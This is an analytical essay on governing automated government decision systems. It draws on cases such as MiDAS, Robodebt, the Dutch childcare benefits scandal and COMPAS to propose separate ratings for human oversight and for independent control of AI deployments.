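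From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, accused people of fraud, decided their cases and imposed penalties by itself. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, 2024).

The State of Michigan reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those findings. Investigators had taken part in the other 22,589, and the state reversed 44% of these, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M*. Human involvement may have helped, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. Either way, an investigator's involvement didn't make a fraud finding reliable. Averaging was a problem here too. At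 an interim stage of the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) linked it to 72% of the reversals in cases that staff had worked on.

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to look for irregular childcare benefit claims. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system as a "black box", and officials had no information about why a claim had scored highly.

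The authorities pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty with huge debts, and more than a thousand children went into foster care, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on dual nationality (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The model caused only part of the harm, because the tax authority also read the law to mean that parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The courts accepted this reading for years.

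### What a tier should have caught

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules, and only the Dutch model learned from data. The US memorandum and the EU's AI Act leave out rules-based software, so neither would cover a new system like Robodebt. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023) takes the better approach of analysing risk without distinguishing between simple algorithms and machine learning. A fixed rule can produce wrong debts as quickly as a learned one, and officials may trust it more because it looks like ordinary arithmetic.

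A tiering questionnaire should ask whether the output can create a debt or penalty, whether the person has to disprove it, and what happens if they don't reply. In Robodebt and MiDAS, failing to reply counted against the person. Someone could therefore end up with a debt because a letter went to their old address, although a missing reply is very weak evidence that they owe money.

The questionnaire should also cover how many adverse decisions the system can issue. Checking 20,000 debts a week at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about 270 full-time staff. If an agency could issue only as many debts as its staff had examined, it would have to hire those people or run a much smaller scheme.

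Only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached a tribunal, too few for appeals to fix the problem case by case, but the rulings could have been used as a warning about the method. A tier could require an agency to stop issuing decisions once tribunals have rejected the same method several times, and to resume only after it wins on that point or changes the method. In Michigan, appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That was reason enough to pause the system and check a random sample, though it doesn't show that 92% of all the findings were wrong, since people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't.

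Carney thinks that regulators should look at the harms themselves in welfare, rather than use risk tiers. He gives the example of Australian benefits software that assigned earnings to the wrong fortnights and produced at least 100,000 over- and underpayments. Officials might have rated the calculation low-risk because each error was small, but he considers the total harm as large as Robodebt's. He also doubts that officials can judge how much a small debt or an accusation hurts someone who has very little money.

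His example is a good argument against rating single decisions. If a fault takes A$10 a fortnight from 100,000 people for two years, together they lose A$52 million, and a rating of the whole deployment should reflect that total. His second objection is harder to answer. Agencies could ask people on benefits to help set the severity scores. A simpler safeguard would be to assign an upper tier to every system that can reduce someone's income, however small the sums.

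A change in the law can make a safe system unlawful. In April 2022 Australia made the cancellation of certain unemployment payments discretionary, but the automated system kept treating it as mandatory. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose findings Carney summarises, also criticised the department for taking ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. A change in the law should therefore trigger a new assessment, as a change in the software does.

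### Four tasks in a benefits office

A benefits office shouldn't have one tier for everything it does, because its tasks do different kinds of harm:

| Task | Typical failure | Suitable human role |
|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions | An eligible person gets a wrong answer and never applies | Staff check a sample of answers, and callers can reach a person |
| Granting a claim in full | The office overpays and later wants the money back | Staff check a sample |
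| Refusing, reducing or stopping a payment | Someone loses money they are entitled to | An official reads the file and decides before the money stops |
| Alleging fraud | An innocent person gets a debt, a penalty and a bad name | An investigator gathers evidence and hears the claimant, and a second official confirms any penalty |

A chatbot that only answers questions can still do harm that no appeal will reveal. In 2024 the news outlet The Markup found that New York City's chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal there. If a benefits chatbot wrongly told part-time workers they were ineligible, those who believed it would not apply, so there would be no refusals to review. The office could check for such errors each week by asking the chatbot questions with known answers.

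Whether software may decide a claim also depends on the legal test. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, separates objective criteria, such as an applicant's age, from judgements, such as whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work. Agencies may be tempted to replace a judgement with something software can count. The Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023) found that governments sometimes changed eligibility criteria to suit automation. A rule requiring ten job applications a month, for example, would be easy to check, but it would treat a carer with two free mornings a week the same as someone with no other duties.

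The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also counts the decision to start an investigation as a judgement, which is a good reason to treat fraud flags seriously even when an investigator makes the final decision. The Dutch student grants agency gave students higher risk scores if they were young, took vocational courses or lived near their parents, according to DataGuidance, and the data protection authority found that this broke the law. Careful checks of the selected students could not have revealed how many wealthier students broke the same rules. An agency can find out by also investigating a random sample. If it finds fraud in 6% of flagged cases and 5% of random ones, the score is barely better than random selection.

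A rule that only staff may decide fraud cases doesn't protect people whose payments stop while they wait. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings, but seven years later, in December 2022, it had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them (Michigan Capitol Confidential). Many of these claims may have come from criminals during the pandemic, but any genuine claimants in the unpaid cases also went without benefits. The tier should set a deadline after which payments resume unless an official has found evidence against the person.

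### Should software grant claims but never refuse them?

One common proposal lets software approve claims but requires a person to make any adverse decision. Canada's immigration department uses a version of this for some visitor visas, where software can find a simple application eligible but only an officer can refuse one.

The proposal makes good use of staff time. Suppose an office's staff spend 30 minutes on each of 100,000 claims. If software grants 60,000 of them, the same staff can spend 75 minutes on each of the other 40,000, where mistakes do the most harm.

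But a grant can later become a debt if the office paid too much. Suppose the software overpays 3% of those 60,000 people by €80 a month, and the office notices after 18 months. 1,800 people then each owe €1,440, and most of them have probably spent the money. Robodebt began as an attempt to recover overpayments. An office that automates grants should bear the cost of its own errors, so it shouldn't reclaim money from people who gave correct information. A time limit would help with other overpayments, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering debts.

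Fast approval can also be unfair even if nobody is wrongly refused. Suppose the software immediately grants 70% of valid claims from people with regular jobs but only 40% from people with casual work, whose payslips are harder to read. If everyone else waits eight weeks, the average wait is 2.4 weeks for the first group and 4.8 for the second. The office should publish waiting times by group, because the difference would not appear in figures on refusals.

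Staff may also become more suspicious of applicants, because fewer of the claims left to them are valid. If 80,000 of 100,000 claims are valid and the software grants 60,000 of those, only half of the remaining 40,000 are valid. An official who sees many invalid claims may start to treat the lack of software approval as evidence against the applicant. Giving staff some claims that the software would have approved could counter this and would also test its approvals.

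Offices also need to define "favourable" carefully, because an approval can also be a partial refusal, as when a claimant entitled to €900 a month gets €600. Software should therefore grant a claim on its own only when it gives applicants everything they asked for, or the full amount the law allows on the facts they supplied. With these limits, automatic grants seem sensible for benefits with objective criteria.

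### How judges use risk scores

Court administration covers scheduling, transcription and reminders, and most of it needs only sampled checks. Reminders need more than that, because a wrong date can lead to an arrest warrant, and an interpreter should check any machine translation of testimony. Pretrial risk scores belong in a much higher tier, because a judge may use them to decide who goes to jail.

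In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider such scores and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compared outcomes before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased. The scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for different trends across the state's regions. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. The same score can therefore have unequal effects if judges follow it selectively.

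A before-and-after comparison can mistake other changes for the effect of the score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) avoided this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the score in some of nearly 1,900 cases and not in the others. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It had no significant effect on racial differences, though it seemed to widen an existing gap between men and women. In later work on the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the score didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge's.

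Other research is more favourable to algorithms. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on arrests in New York City. In their simulation, it could have cut jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who handled similar cases but differed in leniency. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although the other 10% did better.

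These results conflict less than they seem to, because the New York model used machine learning and the simulation assumed that judges would obey it, whereas Dane County tested a simple score that a real judge could ignore. A good prediction doesn't help if judges ignore it, and the Kentucky results suggest that many eventually do. A court should therefore run a randomised trial before it adopts a score, and afterwards publish how often judges override the score for defendants of each racial group.

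Automatic release of low-risk defendants may be more promising than advice to judges. Kentucky also has a programme that releases some people on minor charges without waiting for a judge. A later study by Albright found a modest rise in missed court dates but no detectable rise in new arrests. This is the same asymmetry as in benefits, and it makes more sense here because defendants don't later have to make up for time spent free, whereas benefit recipients may have to repay money.

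### Two meanings of a fair score

In 2016 ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined COMPAS scores in a Florida county. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true, because the two measures are linked:

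f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here f is the share of people who had a high score among those who aren't rearrested, p is the share of the group who are rearrested, v is the share of high scorers who are rearrested, and t is the share of rearrested people who had a high score. Suppose v and t are both 60% in each of two groups. If half of the first group and 30% of the second are rearrested, f is 40% in the first and about 17% in the second.

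When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score therefore can't equalise f, v and t all at once. More data won't settle which of them to prioritise, especially as arrests partly reflect where police patrol. A supplier shouldn't make that choice privately. The tier should require a court or legislature to choose the measure of fairness and the cut-off for a "high" score, and to publish both.

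### Generative AI in research, drafting and judgment

AI legal research tools can invent sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested leading commercial products from 2024 and found false information in 17% to 33% of answers. Newer models are far more capable, so these rates are probably out of date, but false information has reached court orders. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order because the trial judge had signed a lawyer's draft that cited cases that don't exist. That October, two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare faulty orders, which the courts issued without proper checks.

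Ordinary software can check whether a cited case exists, and courts should require this check for every draft. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point. A summary of the evidence can do more damage than a false citation, because the other side will look up the citation but may never see the summary. A judge who uses a summary should give both parties a copy and let them correct it.

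Models may already apply clear rules more consistently than judges. Posner and Saran repeated, with AI models, two experiments that other researchers had run with US federal judges. In the first, from 2025, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did roughly the opposite. In the second, from 2026, GPT-5 correctly identified which state's law applied to a car accident every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

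These were short written exercises, without witnesses or lawyers to point out a mistake, so they don't show that judges get half their real cases wrong. They do weaken the argument that only people can apply the law accurately. Better arguments for a human judge are that many laws deliberately leave room for mercy, and that the public can hold a judge responsible for how they use that discretion. A model could still check a judge's draft for legal errors. A court might also let a model decide small money disputes if both parties agree and either can then have a judge rehear the case from the start. Decisions on liberty or the custody of a child should stay with a judge who has heard the evidence.

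### The legal floor

Putting a use of AI in a low tier can't remove rights the law guarantees. In the United States, the Constitution requires due process before the state takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops welfare payments, because a poor family may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost.

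This test resembles a tiering scheme, but a court applies it from outside the agency. Automation should change the result, because a software fault raises the risk of error for thousands of people at once, and AI can make some safeguards cheaper. An agency that saves millions by automating decisions will find it harder to argue that a hearing costs too much.

Notice has to reach people and tell them enough to respond. Michigan's auditor found that the state had not properly notified people accused through MiDAS in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that Robodebt's letters didn't explain the basis of the debt. If the letter to the student in the earlier example had stated that the office assumed earnings of A$500 in each fortnight, the student could have seen the mistake immediately. Telling the student only that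 a computer helped with the decision would have been almost useless.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A national law can still authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that almost always follows a fraud score could be making automated decisions even if an official approves each one.

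Australian ministries need express legal authority to have a system make decisions under legislation. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the law must also name, by position, a person with ultimate responsibility for those decisions. This makes it clear whom to sue or question in parliament, but it isn't human oversight, because the named person may never have seen the case.

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, three years after the royal commission recommended considering one. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026) notes that a new duty starts on 10 December 2026, but this duty mainly requires organisations to describe such decisions in their privacy policies, which few claimants will read. In September an independent MP introduced a bill that would require notice and let people override automated decisions.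 The government is developing its own safeguards, so it is unlikely to support the bill (Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026)).

### Can a tribunal reproduce the decision?

Appeals also affect how much independent control these uses need. Suppose a rented model helps an office refuse a disability claim in March, the provider retires that version in July, and the tribunal hears the appeal in November. If the tribunal can decide the claim afresh, it needs only the medical evidence and the official's reasons. But it can't test whether a fault in the model also affected other claimants unless someone has kept the old version.

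The office should therefore store the documents the model received, its instructions, its version, its full answer and anything the official changed. It should keep these records on systems it controls, because a supplier in a dispute with the office has little reason to help. For uses in the upper tiers, the office also needs access to each model version it used until the time for appeals has passed. If appeals can take three years and a new version arrives every four months, it needs access to nine versions. An office that runs its own copies can keep them fairly cheaply, while one that rents would need a contract guaranteeing access, which few providers may accept.

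An old version may still give different answers on the same file, since many language models include some randomness. If a model recommends refusal in 60 out of 100 runs, the answer the official saw in March was almost as random as a coin toss. The office could run each doubtful claim five times before deciding it, and have the official start again from the evidence if the answers differ.

A better design leaves less to the model. The model could extract the facts from the payslips and list them with page numbers, while ordinary software owned by the office applies the eligibility rules. The claimant can then check the facts, and anyone can rerun the rules years later. This would also meet much of Carney's demand for transparency. He argues that if no supplier will disclose how its system works, the government should build its own, even if that costs more. Few governments could afford to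 build a leading language model, but most could write and publish their own benefit rules.

However, a government that owns its tool can still keep the way it works secret. Australia developed its own tool to sort unemployed people into different levels of support, and Carney points out that the government kept both the method and its accuracy secret. In May 2026, the government announced that it would replace the tool.

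During a short outage, a benefits office can fall back on paying existing claimants last month's amount and processing new claims by hand. An office with this fallback needs firm control over its records and rules, but it can often rent the model that reads the documents.

Courts need more control over some tasks, partly because the state is often a party to the case. A justice ministry that runs the judges' drafting tool could read a draft ruling against the government, so the court should hold the access rights itself. Draft rulings in trade or sanctions cases should be kept on computers the court controls, out of reach of a foreign supplier's home state, while a rented service is good enough for booking courtrooms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, at sentencing, with written warnings, even though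 the defendant couldn't see how the company weighted the factors. Risk scores should be entirely in public hands, since public alternatives to COMPAS exist.

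## How can oversight and independent control be combined in one scheme?

A court must be able to inspect its pretrial risk score but could manage without it for a month, while an agency under cyberattack might not manage for an hour without its cyber agent. A scheme that gives each deployment a single tier can't record these differences. It also has to combine many separate judgements into one result, and the way it combines them can affect the result as much as the judgements themselves.

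### What an average hides

The TrustX ARC framework, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, scores AI agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. These include machine autonomy, the actions an agent may take, how far harm could spread, how easily someone could undo it, and how sensitive the data is.

Suppose an agent scores 3 for reversibility because it permanently deletes records, and 1 for everything else. Its average is

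(11 × 1 + 3) / 12 = 1.17

which looks low. One of ARC's own examples, an assistant that answers questions from internal documents, has exactly the same average, because it scores 2 on two dimensions and 1 on the other ten. A plain average can't tell an agent that destroys records from one that looks up the holiday policy.

Weights don't really solve this. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes scoring a system from 1 to 3 on four dimensions and making controls mandatory when the weighted average is 2.5 or more. A system that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the others averages 1 + 2w, where w is that dimension's weight. This reaches 2.5 only if w is at least 75%, and the other three dimensions would then share at most 25% of the weight, so none of them could trigger the controls alone.

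Multiplying scores has its own problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates agents with the formula

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

where I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5) and T is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The cap is sensible, because a simple sum would give a harmless read-only agent with 60 tools 32 points, near the top, while the formula gives it 9.2. But an agent with the maximum scores for impact and tools and an autonomy score of 1 gets only 14, and the middle tier starts at 15.2. Software that merely proposes people to bomb could end up in the lowest tier.

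### What a worst-score rule does

ARC sets an agent's tier by its highest score, as the FIPS 199 standard does for US government computer systems, so a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. An agent is in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on everything. ARC also calculates the average score, but this never changes the tier, because an agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score of 2 or 3.

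The drawback is that many agents end up in the top tier. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent, and only 11 of the 84 scores are 3s, yet four of the seven kinds land in the top tier and none in the lowest. If each of twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of agents (1 − 0.9¹²) would get at least one 3 and reach the top tier. Real scores tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but each added dimension still puts more agents in the top tier.

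The rule also lets a single scoring mistake change an agent's tier. In ARC's example, an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 for authority to act, which means "read-only or advisory". The rubric gives a 3 for authority to execute transactions, which seems a much better fit. Correcting that score would move the agent from the middle tier to the top, while raising its average only from 1.25 to 1.42.

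Liu and colleagues accept that some people will find the rule too restrictive, but argue, without offering evidence, that strict governance leads to better innovation in the long run. The more practical worry is that boards might stop paying close attention to what they approve. ARC's top tier involves outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may require board approval. If an organisation had 200 agents in the same mix as the examples, its board might have to approve 114 of them, and would probably start to do so out of habit.

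Australia's experience is more encouraging. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, officials rate eight kinds of risk, take the highest rating as the overall one, and are told to choose the higher rating when in doubt. In an earlier pilot, any risk above low led to a longer assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that agencies assessed 43 uses, of which 22 finished at the first stage as low-risk and only two were high-risk. But the agencies had volunteered, mostly with simple projects, and the report says they may have underrated some of them.

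A scheme can also combine minimum levels with a weighted score, using each for a different purpose, as the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) does. According to the blog dri.es, exposure to foreign law counts for only 10% of the score, so without a minimum level an offer could score zero on it and still get 90% overall. An agency could likewise set the tier by the worst score and use the total to decide which deployments to inspect first.

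### Grids

*Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (Whitford, 2015) explains the grid used in the Pentagon's safety standard for software. Engineers rate how much control the software has and how severe an accident could be, then look up how thoroughly they must check it. If software acts autonomously and could kill someone, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If it only influences an outcome that could kill someone, they may skip the analysis of design and code. Skipping that analysis is reasonable only if the person who acts on the software's output actually checks the output first.

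Kandikatla and Radeljić use a grid to rate a model by its influence on a decision and the consequences of an error. A loan model that scores high on both needs a loan officer with full authority over the decision, while a hospital's appointment scheduler needs only monitoring. But the grid gives a medium rating both to a model with little influence on a grave decision and to one that fully controls a trivial decision. They also want a person to confirm or control a self-driving car's attempts to avoid a collision, but there would not be enough time to do so before the collision.

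Each grid produces a single result, and neither covers who controls the system. ARC's twelve dimensions do not cover this either, because Liu and colleagues leave procurement risk to a later version.

### An illustration with two ratings

The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It rates each deployment from 1 to 4 for human oversight and from 1 to 4 for independent control, and keeps the two ratings separate.

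| Rating | Human oversight | Independent control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mistake causes brief inconvenience. Staff check a sample. | The agency could manage without the system for weeks, and its data is not sensitive. An ordinary contract is enough. |
| 2 | A mistake does limited harm that staff can quickly put right. The system may act alone within tested limits while someone monitors it. | An outage would do serious harm without a fallback, or the data needs protection. The agency may rent the system but keeps its own records and tests a fallback. |
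| 3 | A mistake can cost someone their income or home. A person decides every adverse case from the original evidence, and the agency measures how many errors reviewers catch. | No other service or manual procedure could take over, or outsiders must be able to inspect the system. The government holds a complete copy that it can run and change without the supplier. |
| 4 | A mistake can kill or jail someone. The rules for rating 3 apply to every case, and the deployment also needs an independent trial and senior approval. | The system must work during an attack or a dispute with the supplier's home state, or an enemy would gain by reading or altering it. It runs on computers the government controls, out of the supplier's reach. |

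The oversight rating depends on how badly a mistake could hurt one person, how many people one fault could affect before anyone noticed, and the worst action the system's permissions allow. The control rating depends on what would happen if the system stopped, what would happen if an outsider read or altered it, and whether a court or auditor must be able to examine it.

The worst answer on each scale decides its rating. If each question independently had a 10% chance of getting the most severe answer, 27% of deployments would reach the top of a scale with three questions, compared with 72% on a scale with twelve. A good fallback lowers only the answer to the question about the system stopping.

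The time available to act affects how an agency meets the oversight rating, but not the rating itself. If a system rated 4 has to act before a person could decide, as when a missile approaches a ship, officials set its limits in advance and independent testers try to make it exceed them.

A legal right to control a system isn't enough to satisfy the control rating. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and run it. An agency that holds a copy of a model should prove that it can use the model, for example by running it for a day with the supplier disconnected.

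### Placing the four uses

Software that proposes military targets gets 4 for both oversight and independent control. A wrong proposal can kill someone, and an enemy would gain by reading or altering the target list, or by switching the system off.

A model that decides disability claims gets 3 for oversight, because someone wrongly refused can lose their home. If the medical files are safe from outsiders, the model gets only 2 for control, because staff can take over during an outage and a tribunal can decide an appeal without the model.

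The pretrial risk score rates 4 for oversight because nobody can give back days spent in jail. It rates 3 for control solely because it must be open to inspection, since defendants should be able to challenge its factors and weights.

The cyber agent scores 2 for oversight if it may isolate only ordinary office computers, and only a limited number per hour, because someone would then lose perhaps half an hour to a mistake. It scores 4 for control because it has to work during an attack.

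| Use | Oversight / control | Who checks it | Who controls it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets | 4 / 4 | An officer examines the original evidence for each target, with a cap on targets per officer | The military runs an isolated copy and tests each new version | Analysts choose fewer targets by hand |
| Disability claims | 3 / 2 | An official reads the file before any refusal or cut | The office rents the model but keeps the files, rules and answers | Last month's amount for existing claimants; staff decide new claims, the most urgent first |
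| Pretrial risk | 4 / 3 | A judge hears the defendant and decides, after a trial of whether the score helps | The courts hold the tool and publish its factors, weights and cut-offs | The judge decides without a score |
| Cyber defence | 2 / 4 | An analyst monitors the agent and can reconnect computers | The agency runs it on its own machines, without needing the internet | Simple blocking rules on separate equipment, and an analyst on call |

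The court could fall back on judges deciding without a score, since judges in the Wisconsin trial decided much the same way with and without one. The claims office might want to fall back on a second model as well as its staff. Woodward and Rogoyski think a modest national or regional set of computers for running models could host government work, so several offices could share one. The shared computers should run a different model from the one the offices normally rent, since copies of one model share its defects.

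Merging the two ratings would lose most of this. If the scheme used the higher one, three of the four uses would be rated 4, and the cyber team would need a person to decide what to do about every infected laptop. If it averaged them, the cyber agent would get 3 and the claims model 2.5, even though the claims model needs closer human oversight.

Changing one fact can move either rating:

| Use | Changed fact | Oversight | Control |
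|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets | The software lists the army's own damaged vehicles for repair instead of targets | 4 → 2 | Stays at 4, because the list shows an enemy where the army is weak |
| Disability claims | The office keeps only enough caseworkers to decide refusals | Stays at 3 | 2 → 3, because staff could no longer take over |
| Pretrial risk | The court uses the score only to choose who gets an extra reminder call | 4 → 2 | 3 → 2, because nobody's liberty depends on the weights |
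| Cyber defence | The agent may also disconnect a hospital's network | 2 → 4 | Stays at 4 |

The agency could avoid the last change by leaving decisions about the hospital to a named person. Some changes affect neither rating. For example, if a federal court replaced its own score with COMPAS, the commercial tool with secret weights, the control rating would still be 3, but the court would no longer meet the requirements for that rating.

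### Keeping the ratings current

*Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, from the Responsible AI Institute, the body behind ARC, attributes several failures to rules that suited a system at launch but no longer suited it as it later ran. It describes the best-run institutions as assuming that any outside dependency can change without notice.

Most advice on reassessment covers changes inside the agency. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells officials to revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change. Liu and colleagues list new capabilities, tools and contexts. Neither list includes a change in the supplier's ownership. The European Commission considers the likelihood of a takeover when it grades cloud services, and wants future versions of the grading to distinguish better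 between providers on this risk.

A new permission or data source can raise either rating, so administrators shouldn't be able to add one until someone has redone the assessment. A model update calls for new tests but usually changes neither rating, because a mistake would do the same harm as before.

A takeover may change how much control the agency has, for example if the new owner also owns the company that supplies the fallback. The level of control the agency needs stays the same.

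After a serious incident, the agency should stop the affected function before reconsidering the ratings. *Recursive Governance* similarly separates an agent's tier from the decision to quarantine it, which depends on whether failures elsewhere have reached the agent. A low-rated tool should be as easy to stop as a high-rated one. The Office of Management and Budget already requires US agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly.

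Xavier's automatic controls would settle such responses in advance, so officials who depend on a system would not have to argue about stopping it during a crisis. Incidents, new capabilities or signs of misuse could trigger controls ranging from stricter access to suspension. The regular reviews he proposes would also cover near misses and changes in how much the system does alone. But Xavier has not tested the proposal, and the thresholds are hard to set.

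Suppose a benefits model gets 2% of claims wrong and staff check a random 200 each week. If six errors in a week trigger a suspension, the model will be suspended by chance about one week in five. Raising the threshold to ten errors cuts false alarms to about one every two and a half years, but if the model's error rate then doubled, it would take three or four weeks on average to trigger a suspension. A sensible compromise would be to check a larger sample after six errors in a week and suspend the model after ten, provided the fallback is ready.

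There is also little evidence on reassessment. Australia's pilot was meant to test it, but the pilot lasted only about three months and none of the uses changed enough to need reassessment.

### Do tiers give false precision?

Risk matrices are grids that combine how often a harm happens with how severe it is. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

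These grids can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose that in one grid, a yearly chance above 10% counts as "likely" and a loss above €1 million counts as "large". An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million then gets the top rating. A 9% chance of losing €20 million gets a lower rating because it isn't "likely", although its expected loss is about 15 times greater.

Cox adds that if frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a grid can do worse than choosing at random. Harms from government AI often follow this pattern. A benefits model makes small mistakes every day, while a severe failure in a model shared by forty offices may never happen.

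*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. This is good advice for anything an agency can measure, such as error rates or how long staff take to switch to a fallback. But nobody knows how likely a foreign government is to cut off a model next year, so a precise percentage would be more misleading than an ordinal rating.

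The two-rating scheme is less exposed to Cox's criticism because it sets minimum requirements and doesn't rank risks by size. It is therefore unsuitable for setting an agency's spending priorities. The ratings are still judgements, and officials will sometimes disagree about them. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses from the pilot named the risk assessment as challenging.

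The pilot asked officials to rate risks after allowing for safeguards, so they had to judge the safeguards too. The current Australian tool has them rate the risk before any new safeguards, which is simpler and removes the temptation to promise safeguards to get a lower score. Agencies could also have two people rate each deployment separately and publish how often the two ratings differ.

*For AI Developers*, from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, has developers list what a system can do, such as send official emails or run code, and then identify the risks of each capability instead of giving the system an overall score. This list is better than a tier for choosing technical limits. It is less useful for deciding who must approve a system, because the same capability can matter more in one use than another. An email demanding repayment of a debt, for example, matters much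 more than one confirming an appointment. An agency could use the tier to decide who must approve a system and the list to choose its technical limits.

A rating can also replace the work it is supposed to prompt. Whitford warns that weapons programmes often stop analysing the safety of their software once they have looked up its place in the grid.

### Uses that no tier should allow

The two-rating scheme needs a check for prohibited uses before anyone assigns a rating, because any tier implies that an agency may go ahead once it has met the requirements. Some uses should not go ahead whatever the safeguards. A system that tracks people because they criticise the government does more harm the better it works, so neither testing nor human review would help. The EU's AI Act therefore bans some practices before it classifies the rest, and the American *Framework to Advance AI Governance and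 Risk Management in National Security* listed prohibited uses beside high-impact ones.

Officials should also ask at that stage whether they need AI at all. Australia's guidance has them describe alternatives without AI, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

Deciding is harder when the aim is legitimate but the technology may not be good enough. Liu and colleagues cite Mitchell and others, who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Read broadly, this argument could rule out a cyber agent that isolates a laptop and tells an analyst afterwards, which seems excessive. A requirement that a system can't yet meet works like a ban until someone shows that the system meets it.

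Officials under pressure can waive requirements or accept poor evidence that they have been met. If one wrong approval could be catastrophic, as with letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, a ban is therefore safer, even if the technology might one day be reliable. Such bans belong in legislation, which is harder to repeal than the American framework was.
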